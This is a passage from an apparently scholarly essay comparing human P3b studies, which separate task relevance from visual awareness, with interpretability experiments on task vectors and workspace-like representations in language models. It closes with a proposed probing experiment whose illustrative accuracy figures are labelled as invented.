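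The model had therefore amplified the property the task required without visibly weakening the other one. The directions came from images with no task, so this is also some evidence that the same encoding survives a change of task, which is the stronger sense of preservation. The test is incomplete because the strength of a component doesn't show how accurately a probe could read it. But it does show that a task can change the encoding of the input at the input's own tokens. The contrast with spelling may come from the measurements, since a property that is already easy to decode can become stronger without its probe becoming more accurate.

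These changes seem to affect the answer. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens from some layer onwards, the model became less confident in the correct shape and colour, even when they froze them only in the last few layers. Freezing also prevents any other processing at those tokens, so amplification may explain only part of the drop in confidence.

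## How did P3b studies separate relevance from seeing?

Researchers who measure the P3b in people also keep a stimulus fixed while they change the task, and they can ask participants whether they saw it. They can therefore vary whether a person sees the stimulus separately from whether it matters to the person's task.

Researchers record the wave by measuring small voltage changes with electrodes on the scalp. Other brain activity masks the response to any single stimulus, so they average recordings over many presentations. The P3b is the positive wave in this average that usually falls between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the stimulus. For example, if someone counts the rare high tones in a series of low ones, the high tones produce a large P3b.

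### Why the P3b looked like a sign of consciousness

According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when information about it becomes available to many brain systems at once, such as those for memory, language and the control of action. *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness* (Pitts, Padwal and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, in which widespread networks that include the frontal and parietal regions suddenly become active together. The theory calls this ignition.

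The P3b seemed to fit this description, since it comes late and probably reflects activity in many regions. Masking experiments, in which researchers hide a brief image by showing other images just before or after it, also matched the theory's prediction that only visible images would produce a P3b.

Boncompte and Cosmelli (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception*, found the same pattern without changing the stimulus. They showed people a small grey dot that moved downwards for a tenth of a second among many flickering dots. They set the number of flickering dots for each person so that the movement should be noticeable about half the time. In the 15 people they analysed, the P3b was much larger when the person noticed the movement.

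But these people pressed a button when they saw the dot move and did nothing when they didn't. They took 620 milliseconds on average to respond, and the researchers measured the P3b between 400 and 500 milliseconds, when people were probably deciding and preparing to press. The P3b could therefore reflect either seeing the dot move or deciding and preparing to respond.

Asking for an answer on every trial doesn't solve the problem, because someone who saw the dot has to remember it and choose an answer that describes it, while someone who saw nothing has nothing to remember or describe. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting one's perception*, Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014) compare this difficulty to finding out whether a refrigerator's light is on when the door is closed, since opening the door to check turns the light on.

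### A square that half the participants missed

Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012), in *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, avoided this problem by asking only after hundreds of presentations. They relied on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else.

Their participants looked at a grid of 400 short white lines inside a ring of eight red discs. About once a second, the lines turned to new angles for 300 milliseconds. The new arrangement was random half the time, some of the lines formed a square 40 percent of the time, and they formed a diamond 10 percent of the time. The ring rotated slightly each time the lines changed, and occasionally one disc was dimmer than the others.

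The experiment had three phases, each with the same kinds of stimuli and 240 squares. In the first, participants pressed a key whenever they saw a dim disc. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed any patterns in the lines. They also showed participants six patterns, four of which had never appeared, and had them rate how confident they were that they had seen each one. In the second phase, participants looked for dim discs again. In the third, they ignored the discs and looked for diamonds.

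Of the 38 participants, 20 had not noticed the square in the first phase. After the second phase, everyone reported having seen it. Some recordings were too noisy to use, which left 16 people who had missed the square at first and 16 who had noticed it.

The 2012 paper focused on earlier brain responses, and Pitts, Padwal and colleagues later measured the P3b in the same recordings. The table gives the P3b's size in microvolts (millionths of a volt), as the response to squares minus the response to random lines.

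| Phase | Was the square relevant? | People who missed it in phase 1 | People who noticed it in phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, looking for dim discs | No | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| 2, looking for dim discs | No | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 3, looking for diamonds | Yes | 3.06 | 4.10 |

For the people who missed the square at first, comparing the first two phases isolates awareness. They noticed the square in the second phase, when it was still irrelevant, and their P3b didn't change reliably. Comparing the second and third phases isolates relevance. They knew about the square in both, but they had to tell it apart from a diamond only in the third, and a large P3b appeared then. They never pressed a key for a square, so preparing a movement can't explain the P3b.

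The phases have to come in this order because nobody can go back to not knowing about the square, so practice or tiredness might affect comparisons between phases. The researchers reduced this problem by subtracting the response to random lines within each phase. They could also compare the two groups within the first phase, when half the participants noticed the square and half didn't. Neither group had a measurable P3b.

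Awareness did affect an earlier response. Between 300 and 340 milliseconds, squares produced a more negative voltage than random lines over the back of the head, but only when people had noticed the squares. Other researchers call a similar response the visual awareness negativity. Between 220 and 260 milliseconds, responses to squares and random lines differed even in people who said they had seen no pattern, so their visual systems had evidently distinguished the two.

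### What did people see while they were looking for dim discs?

Boncompte and Cosmelli object that participants judged their awareness of the squares from memory, after a block of 600 stimuli. Some people may have seen a square in the first phase and forgotten it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues found that people who say they missed an unexpected object can still, as a group, answer questions about its features better than chance. Participants may therefore have had some awareness of the squares in the first phase.

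This is a smaller problem for the P3b, because the wave was also missing in the second phase, when everyone noticed the square. A more serious problem is that people may have noticed only a few of the 240 squares in that phase. Pitts and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and only seven of the 32 participants thought they had seen the square more than 100 times. If only the noticed squares produced a P3b, the average over all 240 would be small.

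The data limit this explanation. If every noticed square produced a P3b as large as in the third phase, and the people who had first missed the square noticed half of the squares in the second phase, their average would have been about 1.5 microvolts instead of the measured 0.23. The published statistics are compatible with a true average of up to about 0.8 microvolts, which rules out a full-sized P3b on half of the squares but not on a fifth.

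The questions after the first phase also gave people a reason to look for patterns in the second phase, so the square may not have been completely irrelevant. That should have made a P3b more likely, but none appeared.

The third phase also moved people's attention from the ring to the lines in the middle, so the P3b might have appeared because they were attending to a different place. In a second experiment, Pitts and colleagues adjusted the stimuli and tasks to keep spatial attention the same, and showed the irrelevant shapes at different times from the relevant stimuli. The irrelevant shapes still produced no P3b.

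### Varying visibility and relevance independently

The three phases don't include a stimulus that matters to the task but that people can't see. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard added this case in a masking experiment, analyzing data from 18 of the 26 participants. They used similar lines, but on some trials they turned four of them red instead of arranging them in a square. The square or red lines appeared for either 300 milliseconds, which made them easy to see, or about 16 milliseconds, after which a new random arrangement hid them.

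In some blocks, participants looked for diamonds, which made the squares relevant. In other blocks, they looked for displays with three red lines, which made the displays with four red lines relevant. The squares and four-line displays were never targets. In a later test, the 18 participants detected about 98 percent of the longer stimuli and none of the shorter ones. The table gives the P3b in microvolts, again after subtracting the response to random white lines.

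| Stimulus | Square | Four red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and relevant | 7.72 | 8.28 |
| Visible and irrelevant | not significant | 1.73 |
| Hidden and relevant | not significant | 1.31 |
| Hidden and irrelevant | not significant | not significant |

A large P3b appeared only when the stimulus was both visible and relevant. Making a square relevant had a large effect on the wave when people could see the square and no measurable effect when it was hidden, so visibility and relevance didn't each add a fixed amount. The P3b therefore isn't a pure measure of relevance either, because the brain has to detect a stimulus before its relevance can make much difference.

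The red lines complicate the result because they produced a small P3b even when they were visible but irrelevant, perhaps because participants had been looking for red lines in other blocks. Hidden red lines also produced a small P3b, which could mean that the wave can occur without awareness. But Pitts and colleagues excluded five of the original participants for detecting some of the hidden red lines in the later test, and the others may occasionally have glimpsed red during the recording. They didn't ask about awareness on each trial, so they can't tell whether this happened.

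The comparison between relevant and irrelevant stimuli is more reliable than the one between visible and hidden stimuli, because the displays were the same in both cases. Visible and hidden stimuli also differed in duration, and subtracting the response to random lines may not have removed all the effects of that difference.

### Removing the report

In these experiments, participants never had to describe the squares as they appeared. The group that published Cohen et al. (2024) made a more direct comparison in 2020, using the kind of masking experiment that had first linked the P3b to consciousness. They tested the same people with and without a report on each trial. An experiment without such reports is called a no-report paradigm.

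The researchers showed participants line drawings of animals and objects for 33 milliseconds. Masks immediately before and after a drawing hid it, while masks 200 milliseconds away left it visible. In the first half of the experiment, participants only counted occasional green circles. In the second half, they reported after every trial whether they had seen an animal, an object or nothing. The researchers tested 33 people and analysed data from the 20 who met their preset criteria.

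They then repeated the experiment without masks, comparing drawings with blank screens in another 20 people. The table gives the average voltage in microvolts between 300 and 600 milliseconds.

| Condition | Visible drawing | Hidden drawing or blank screen |
|---|---|---|
| With masks, reporting drawings | 7.98 | −0.43 |
| With masks, counting circles | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Without masks, reporting drawings | 6.55 | 1.78 |
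| Without masks, counting circles | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Visible drawings produced a large P3b when people reported the drawings, but this effect disappeared when they counted circles instead. An experiment can miss an effect because it is too small, but the researchers also compared how well the data fitted a P3b and no P3b. In both experiments, the data from the counting task strongly favoured no P3b.

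After the counting blocks, the researchers gave participants a surprise memory test. In the masking experiment, participants said they remembered 86 percent of the visible drawings, 4 percent of the hidden ones and 3 percent of drawings that had never appeared. In the experiment without masks, participants recognised 69 percent of the drawings from their names alone. They must have identified many of the drawings at some point, even though they had no reason to.

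This is better evidence than the questionnaire about squares, because participants had to recognise several different drawings rather than one repeated shape. It still doesn't show that people saw a drawing every time. Each visible drawing appeared about 30 times in the counting blocks of the masking experiment, and noticing it once might have been enough to remember it.

### Are irrelevant stimuli harder to see?

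People may see an irrelevant stimulus less clearly than a relevant one, even if they see it every time. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested this with striped patches and the same green-circle design. After each block, participants adjusted the contrast of a new patch until it matched the patches they remembered, whose true contrast was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, participants set the new patch to 0.566 after reporting the patches and to 0.326 after counting circles.

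Order doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues had other participants report the patches in both blocks, the two settings, 0.534 and 0.584, did not differ significantly. Irrelevant patches therefore seem to have looked fainter, although people made these judgments from memory too. They may have seen the patches normally but remembered them poorly because they had paid little attention to them.

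The researchers then recorded brain activity from 20 people and added a block in which participants reported patches with a real contrast of only 0.3. If the P3b disappears in no-report blocks because the patches look faint, it should also shrink when people report patches that really are faint. Chen and colleagues found a similar P3b at both contrasts.

This makes fainter experience an unlikely explanation for the missing P3b. The experiment less convincingly rules out that people who were counting circles might have missed some patches completely. Lowering a patch's contrast isn't the same as withdrawing attention from it, since people who report a faint patch still notice it.

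*The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022) raises a broader version of this worry. People with little to do may start daydreaming, so the difference between the two conditions could reflect how engaged participants are. The memory tests suggest that participants hadn't stopped seeing the drawings altogether, but the tests can't show what someone was thinking about on a given trial.

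### Separating report from relevance

Removing the report also makes the stimulus less relevant, so we can't tell from the green-circle experiments which change matters. Two experiments on touch help separate the effects of the two changes.

*Dissociating Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing* (Schröder, Nierhaus and Blankenburg, 2021) still had participants report what they felt, but made the report equally demanding whether or not they felt anything. Participants received weak electrical pulses, only some of which they could feel. In one task, they said whether they had felt a pulse. In the other, they saw a signal that stood for "pulse" or "no pulse" and judged whether it matched what they had felt. In this matching task, feeling nothing was as useful for the answer as feeling a pulse, and either could lead to the answer "match".

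Felt pulses produced a larger late positive wave than unfelt ones when people reported them directly, but not in the matching task. Schröder and colleagues point out that a lack of conscious access can't explain the missing difference, because people had to use what they felt to answer. They propose that conscious access happens earlier, at about 150 milliseconds. Daydreaming can't explain the missing difference either, because participants had to attend to their sensations in both tasks.

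The result concerns the difference between felt and unfelt pulses, not the presence of the wave. A workspace theorist could reply that people who notice they felt nothing, and use this to answer, are conscious of the absence, so both kinds of trial might produce ignition and a P3b. But on that view, we still couldn't tell from the P3b whether someone had felt the pulse.

In *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity*, Giorgi, Bonomi and colleagues (2025) varied the relevance of pulses delivered to the wrists of 30 participants. The pulses came at two strengths, one just above the weakest pulse each person could detect and one strong enough to make the thumb twitch. Participants received the pulses passively in one condition. In the other two, they counted either the pulses or flashes on a screen, and gave their count at the end of each series.

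Counting the pulses increased the late positive wave at both strengths, compared with either other condition. Counting flashes while ignoring the pulses gave about the same response to the pulses as doing nothing. Having to remember and report a number therefore wasn't enough to increase the response; the pulses had to be relevant to the task.

The stronger pulses give better evidence because people could easily feel them in every condition. With the weaker ones, attention might have helped people feel pulses they would otherwise have missed, in which case relevance would have changed awareness as well. An earlier negative response, around 140 milliseconds, which researchers have linked to awareness of touch, did increase with relevance for the weak pulses but not for the strong ones.

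Giorgi and colleagues set out to confirm that the P3b disappears without a report, but a smaller late positive response remained when people were passive. This doesn't necessarily contradict the visual experiments, because those subtracted the response to a random pattern, a hidden drawing or a blank screen, whereas Giorgi and colleagues measured the whole response to a pulse. The remaining response may include late activity that has little to do with the P3b in the visual experiments. A clearly felt pulse may also attract some attention even when it doesn't matter.

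The visual and tactile experiments together give strong evidence that relevance greatly increases the P3b, even when people perceive the stimulus whether or not it is relevant. But they don't show which mental process relevance adds. A person looking for diamonds has to compare each square with a diamond, decide that it doesn't match and perhaps update a memory of what has appeared. The P3b could reflect any of these steps.

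### What remains open about consciousness

People can also think about a stimulus without reporting it. Someone who sees a drawing of a penguin while counting circles may silently name the penguin or notice that the drawing has appeared before. Cohen et al. accept that no-report experiments may not remove all such processing. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings made inside the skull, notes that these experiments exclude only observable reports, not private judgments.

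When a brain response survives without a report, private judgments might have caused it, so it is hard to call the response a sign of consciousness. This doesn't help the case for the P3b, because if people were silently naming the drawings, they were certainly seeing them, and there was still no P3b.

Workspace theorists can give up the P3b as a marker of conscious perception without giving up their theory. The theory requires information to be available to many systems, but the person need not use it. Pitts and colleagues assume that their visible but irrelevant squares were available in this sense, because participants could have described them if asked. The P3b would then reflect the use of the information, and ignition might involve activity that scalp electrodes don't pick up well. This reply is reasonable, but it means abandoning a specific prediction that the theory's supporters had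 made for years.

The 2020 experiments contain a hint of other late activity. Between 600 and 800 milliseconds, visible drawings changed the voltage over the front and back of the head whether or not people reported them. The researchers hadn't planned to look for this. Their masks had disrupted early visual processing, so the later difference might result from that disruption rather than be a sign of awareness.

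In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a larger test of what happens in the frontal cortex when a stimulus is irrelevant. The consortium includes supporters of workspace theory and of a rival theory, integrated information theory, who agreed on their predictions in advance. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Participants looked for particular targets. When the targets were one face and one object, for example, other faces and objects were relevant, while letters and symbols were not.

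The researchers could tell from activity in the frontal cortex whether participants were seeing a face or an object, even when both were irrelevant to the task. This supports the workspace theorists' claim that the frontal cortex receives information about what a person sees, not only about what the person has to do. But the researchers couldn't tell which way a face was turned, although participants could presumably see it. Workspace theory had also predicted a second burst of activity when the image disappeared, and the researchers generally didn't find one. The theory's supporters can reply that participants had no reason to notice exactly when the image disappeared.

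The consortium's results don't restore the case for the P3b as a marker of consciousness, since the experiment didn't measure it. They also can't show that the frontal activity depends on consciousness, because every image was easy to see. To test that, researchers would need to compare seen and unseen images that are both irrelevant to the task, as in the first two phases of the square experiment.

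The earlier negative response is a better candidate for a marker of awareness than the P3b, because it appeared for visible stimuli whether or not they were relevant. But in the masking experiment, it was about twice as large for relevant squares as for irrelevant ones (−3.19 compared with −1.58 microvolts). Pitts and colleagues suggest that a separate response to attention may overlap with it, or that the whole response may reflect attention to an object rather than awareness of the object.

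All these experiments also depend on a report, even if it comes ten minutes later or from other trials, because there is no other accepted way to establish that a person saw something. Duman and colleagues describe the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between having an experience and having its content available for reasoning and action. If an experience can occur without its content ever becoming available, participants couldn't report it, and researchers would count the stimulus as unseen.

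## Does moving a task vector do for a model what changing relevance does for a person?

In a P3b study, researchers present the same stimulus when it is relevant to the task and when it is not, and record the brain's response. Researchers do nearly the reverse in the usual vector experiment, where they try one task vector on many queries and score the model's answers.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Measured |
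|---|---|---|---|
| P3b study | Stimulus | Its relevance to the task | Brain's response to the stimulus |
| Usual vector experiment | Task vector | Query | Whether the answer fits the task |
| Conflicting-task test | Whole prompt | Task vector | Which task the answer fits |
| Preservation test | Input | Task | What a probe can read about the input |

The usual experiment can show that a vector is portable, but it doesn't compare the model's internal response to one input under two tasks. The conflicting-task test comes closer. When Hendel and colleagues patched an "-ing" vector into a prompt full of past-tense examples, they changed the task and kept the prompt the same, but they measured only the answer. The preservation test best matches a P3b study because it also examines what happens inside the model.

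### Changing the task without changing the prompt

In one respect, models allow a cleaner experiment than people do. To make a stimulus relevant to a person, researchers have to give new instructions, which can also change where the person looks, how hard they try and what they expect. People also remember earlier conditions, which is why Pitts and colleagues couldn't reverse the order of their three phases. A vector can change a model's task while every token of the prompt stays the same. Researchers can then remove the vector and test another task from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.

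Brain damage is perhaps the nearest human equivalent. In *Is the prefrontal cortex necessary for establishing cognitive sets?*, Rowe, Sakai and colleagues studied patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex on one side. They told the patients whether to perform a spatial or a verbal memory task, then presented the items 4 to 12 seconds later. The patients more often wrongly repeated what they had done on the previous trial, so the damage seems to have made it harder to switch tasks. But damage can only take something away, so it can't put a patient who is preparing for the spatial task into the state that goes with the verbal one.

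Testing a model also avoids part of the refrigerator-door problem. Once researchers had asked people about the squares, everyone noticed them. Researchers can ask a model about an irrelevant feature on every trial, because a question placed after the text doesn't change the states at the text's tokens. However, a person who recognises a drawing in a surprise test has to remember it, while a model can still attend to the text when it answers. A model's correct answer would therefore show that the information was available, but not that the model had used it before the question.

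### Averaging and the position of the vector

Researchers compute a function vector by averaging over many queries, which removes the content of individual inputs. The vector's lack of input content therefore isn't evidence that the model represents its task separately from its input. P3b researchers also average, but over many presentations of the same kind of stimulus, so their average still contains the response to that stimulus.

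This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the vector alone. But the run that receives the vector still has a separate hidden state for each input, and researchers can examine those states without averaging them. Injection suits this purpose better than patching. If *h*(hot) and *h*(small) are the last token's states for two queries, adding *v* to both leaves the difference between them intact:

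(*h*(hot) + *v*) − (*h*(small) + *v*) = *h*(hot) − *h*(small)

Patching replaces both states with the same vector, so the difference at that layer becomes zero. Later layers have to retrieve information about the query from its tokens again. A probe at the patched position would detect no information about the input, but only because the researchers had overwritten it.

Another problem is that a vector at the last token can't affect the query's earlier tokens. A probe on those tokens would therefore show their representations unchanged, whether or not a change of task normally alters them. In a P3b study, by contrast, people know their task before the stimulus appears, so relevance could affect how the brain processes the stimulus from the start.

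Researchers can deal with this by placing the vector before the query, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues did with their instruction vectors. They scored only the model's answers, but one could also probe the query's tokens in such runs. However, their vectors worked much less well than written instructions. If the query's encoding didn't change, the vector might have been too weak, so the test is informative only when the vector makes the model perform the task reliably.

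### A task set is not a response

*Task set and prefrontal cortex* (2008) defines a task set as a configuration of cognitive processes that a person actively maintains for a later task. An instruction vector fits this definition fairly well, since it forms before the query and affects how the model handles the query. A function vector has a similar effect, although researchers usually take it from a token after the query. The P3b is different because it is a response to a stimulus.

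The measurements in the square experiment make the difference precise. For people who had missed the square at first, the P3b was 3.06 microvolts once squares became relevant, up from 0.23 in the phase before. Each figure is itself a difference between squares and random lines, so the effect of relevance is a difference between differences:

[*V*(relevant, square) − *V*(relevant, random)] − [*V*(irrelevant, square) − *V*(irrelevant, random)] = 3.06 − 0.23 = 2.83

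If the voltage were the sum of a task part and a stimulus part, the result would be zero. The P3b effect is therefore an interaction between task and stimulus, in the same sense as for hidden states. It can't be the counterpart of a function vector, which estimates something like the task part *a*(*t*).

The injected vector corresponds more closely to the instruction that makes a stimulus relevant, and the P3b to the model's later response to the input. Because the vector is the same for every input, it cancels out of the subtraction at the layer where researchers add it, so any change in the interaction at later layers must come from the model's own processing.

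### The same dots under two tasks

Studies of task-dependent decisions are a closer biological comparison than the P3b, because they measure how the brain encodes a stimulus's features as the task changes. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to judge displays of moving coloured dots. On each trial, a cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, so the same display could require different answers. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

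The researchers recorded from about 1,400 units (single neurons or small groups) in and around an area of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They tested whether the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches this area, and found no evidence that it does. The irrelevant feature had little effect on the monkeys' choices, but information about it was still present in the neural activity. Single neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour, task and choice. Across the population, these variables corresponded to different patterns of activity, except that colour and choice were hard to separate in one monkey. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) also reports both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in this area.

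*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) found a different pattern in people's brain scans. The 32 participants learned to accept or reject pictures of trees by how leafy they were in one context and by how many branches they had in the other. The researchers trained a decoder to read a feature from the scans in the context where it mattered, then tested it in the other context. The decoder still worked in the early visual cortex, but not reliably in three frontal and parietal regions.

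This is the stronger form of the preservation test, so a failure could mean that those regions encode an irrelevant feature differently rather than losing it. But in a separate analysis, trees that differed only in the irrelevant feature produced more similar activity there, which suggests that those regions did encode the feature more weakly.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. When Flesch and colleagues reanalysed the monkey data, they found both features early in the trial and mainly the relevant one later. They saw this pattern clearly in only one monkey, because the other monkey's activity mostly reflected a single feature.

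Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, suggest another explanation. They trained small artificial networks on the dots task. A linear decoder could read the direction of motion equally well whether or not it was relevant, but pushing a network's activity along the decoder's direction hardly changed its choices. They then fitted a simple circuit to the activity, in which task nodes could inhibit the nodes for motion and colour. Pushing activity along the direction this circuit gave for motion did change the choices, and the network suppressed the motion signal along that direction when motion was irrelevant.

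An irrelevant feature can therefore be fully decodable in one direction even though it is suppressed in the direction that affects the choice. Langdon and Engel found similar suppression in the monkey recordings, and it was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes. The researchers couldn't intervene in the monkeys' brains, so the causal evidence comes from the artificial networks.

It is also unclear where in the brain the task has its effect. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys. The task changed how the prefrontal cortex processed its inputs in one model, and subtly changed the inputs themselves in the other. Both fitted equally well. According to *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*,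 researchers still disagree about whether the brain blocks irrelevant evidence early, and even a large change in the input matters only if it lies in a direction that affects the decision.

The first visual area of the cortex can also carry information about the task. *Continuous multiplexed population representations of task context* reports that in six of eight mice, the task was easier to decode from this area when the animal followed the rule consistently. Finding the task there doesn't by itself show that the encoding of the image has changed. Researchers have a better chance of settling such questions in a transformer, because they can record every state at the text's tokens and at the last token in the same run.

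### What would count as seeing?

P3b studies could separate relevance from seeing because there was independent evidence that people saw the irrelevant stimuli. Pitts and colleagues count someone as aware of a stimulus if the person could report it, even if nobody asks at the time. If we applied this definition directly to a model, it would count as aware of nearly everything in the prompt, since it can attend to any earlier token when someone asks about it.

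Researchers sometimes use an indirect sign of perception in people, such as eye movements. Duman and colleagues explain that researchers ideally check the sign against people's reports before using it when nobody is reporting. This is hard to do with a model because its reports about itself are not trusted as a standard. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) points out that some models will claim to be conscious when asked one question and deny it when asked another. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) adds that a model might produce a report to meet the criteria for consciousness.

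*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) found that fairly small models consistently denied being sentient, and that classifiers trained on their internal states gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. But whether a model is sentient is a different question from whether it noticed a particular feature. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) comes closer to the second question. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into open models and found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts. A model's report that it noticed something is therefore poor evidence that it can identify what it noticed.

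Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a mechanism instead, searching Claude Sonnet 4.5 for information that the model is ready to put into words. For every token in the vocabulary, they found the direction at each layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that token later, averaged over many contexts. They call this set of directions the J-space and compare it with the global workspace.

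*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses several results that resemble the P3b design. Claude tracks how many characters are in a line, but the count appears in the J-space only when the task requires it. When someone asks Claude to identify the tense of a passage that follows, a concept for the tense appears in the J-space while the model processes the passage. Relevance isn't always necessary, since the language of a Spanish passage appeared there even when the task didn't involve identifying it.

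In another experiment, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it. Depending on the task, it then had to name that country or a different one. Removing the concept of France from the earlier J-space layers had little effect when Claude had to name France, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. The same information about the input therefore mattered much more for the second task.

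Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory, interpret the J-space as a close functional parallel to the human workspace. They propose giving models the tests that researchers use on people, including patients. One test would show a model an image at increasing contrast and check whether the image's representation in the J-space switches on suddenly, as the theory predicts, while earlier layers respond gradually.

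The history of the P3b suggests a problem with using the J-space as a sign of seeing. If some features enter the J-space only when they are relevant to the task, a feature's absence may reflect the task rather than a failure to perceive it. The P3b was a poor marker of awareness because it also depended on task relevance. Workspace theorists could reply that information outside the workspace really is unconscious until the task calls for it. Testing that reply would require a sign of awareness that doesn't assume their theory.

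In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research so far. But they follow Block in separating access to information from experience, and remain very uncertain whether language models have experiences. They also doubt that the evidence establishes a single workspace. The J-space could be a collection of separate representations with little in common except that they make certain words more likely. It may also miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

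Researchers can also borrow from consciousness research in more modest ways. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) models blindsight in artificial agents. People with blindsight can respond correctly to stimuli that they say they don't see, and the corresponding test compares an agent's accuracy with its ability to judge its own accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) argues that researchers should use artificial systems to test whether the mechanisms in a theory produce the effects it predicts, instead of trying to decide whether a given system is conscious.

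Task vectors are also most defensibly used to study how relevance changes the processing of an input, because this doesn't require assuming that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Anyone who treats these mechanisms as evidence of consciousness has to make that assumption. *AI and Consciousness* notes that biological naturalists, who tie consciousness to living organisms, reject it.

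### One text, two tasks

Such an experiment could use 400 short film reviews, with 100 for each combination of positive or negative sentiment and past or present tense, so that neither feature predicts the other. Every prompt would start with the same key, in which "A" stands for positive or past and "B" for negative or present. As in the monkey experiment, the irrelevant feature could push the model towards the wrong answer.

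In the instruction condition, the next sentence is an instruction to judge either the sentiment or the tense. The review follows, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". In the injection condition, the sentence is just "Judge the review", and the researchers set the task by injecting a vector they made from other reviews. They inject it either at the end of this sentence, where the review's tokens can attend to it, or at the final colon, where it can't affect them. They keep only vectors that produce nearly the same accuracy as the written instructions, and compare them with random vectors of the same length.

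The researchers then probe for both features at the review's tokens and at the final colon. For each feature, they train an original probe under the task that needs the feature and test it under the other task, where they also train a new probe. The table gives invented accuracies in percent for the irrelevant feature at a middle layer, with written instructions. Chance is 50 percent, and accuracy is 95 percent at both positions when the feature is relevant.

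| Invented pattern | Review, original probe | Review, new probe | Final colon, original probe | Final colon, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reading | 94 | 95 | 51 | 52 |
| Full preservation | 94 | 95 | 91 | 93 |
| Recoding | 58 | 94 | 54 | 90 |
| Early loss | 55 | 60 | 51 | 52 |

Under selective reading, the model would encode the review the same way whatever the task, but the task would affect which information reaches the final colon. This would resemble the results for people judging trees, whose visual cortex represented both features while frontal regions represented the relevant one more strongly.

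With full preservation, the irrelevant feature also reaches the final colon, so the researchers would need to test whether it affects the answer. During the tense task, they could take the part of the state that the sentiment probe reads and swap it between a positive and a negative review. If the probabilities of "A" and "B" hardly changed, the feature would be decodable there but have little influence on the choice. They should make the same swap during the sentiment task to check that it can change the answer when sentiment matters.

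Recoding would mislead a researcher who used only the original probe into concluding that the information had gone.

Early loss would be the strongest evidence that relevance changes the encoding of the input itself. The researchers should still add a question about the irrelevant feature after the review, because the feature might remain readable at the review's tokens in earlier layers, where the question's tokens could pick it up. If the model also failed this question but could answer it after a neutral instruction, the loss would affect what the model can do later.

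As a counterpart to the P3b effect, the researchers could measure how far apart positive and negative reviews are along the sentiment probe's direction at the final colon. If, for example, the distance is 8 under the sentiment task and 1 under the tense task, the interaction is 8 − 1 = 7. When the researchers inject the two vectors at the final colon, the interaction must be zero at the layer of injection, so they can check later layers to find where it appears.

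Comparing a written instruction with an injected vector would show whether moving a vector has the same effects as changing relevance. Suppose an instruction to judge sentiment lowers the accuracy of a newly trained probe for tense on the review's tokens from 95 to 60 percent. If a vector injected before the review produces the same answers but leaves the probe's accuracy at 94 percent, the vector has transferred the task but not the instruction's effect on how the model encodes the review. If the vector also lowers accuracy to about 60 percent, and random vectors don't change it, the vector has reproduced both effects.
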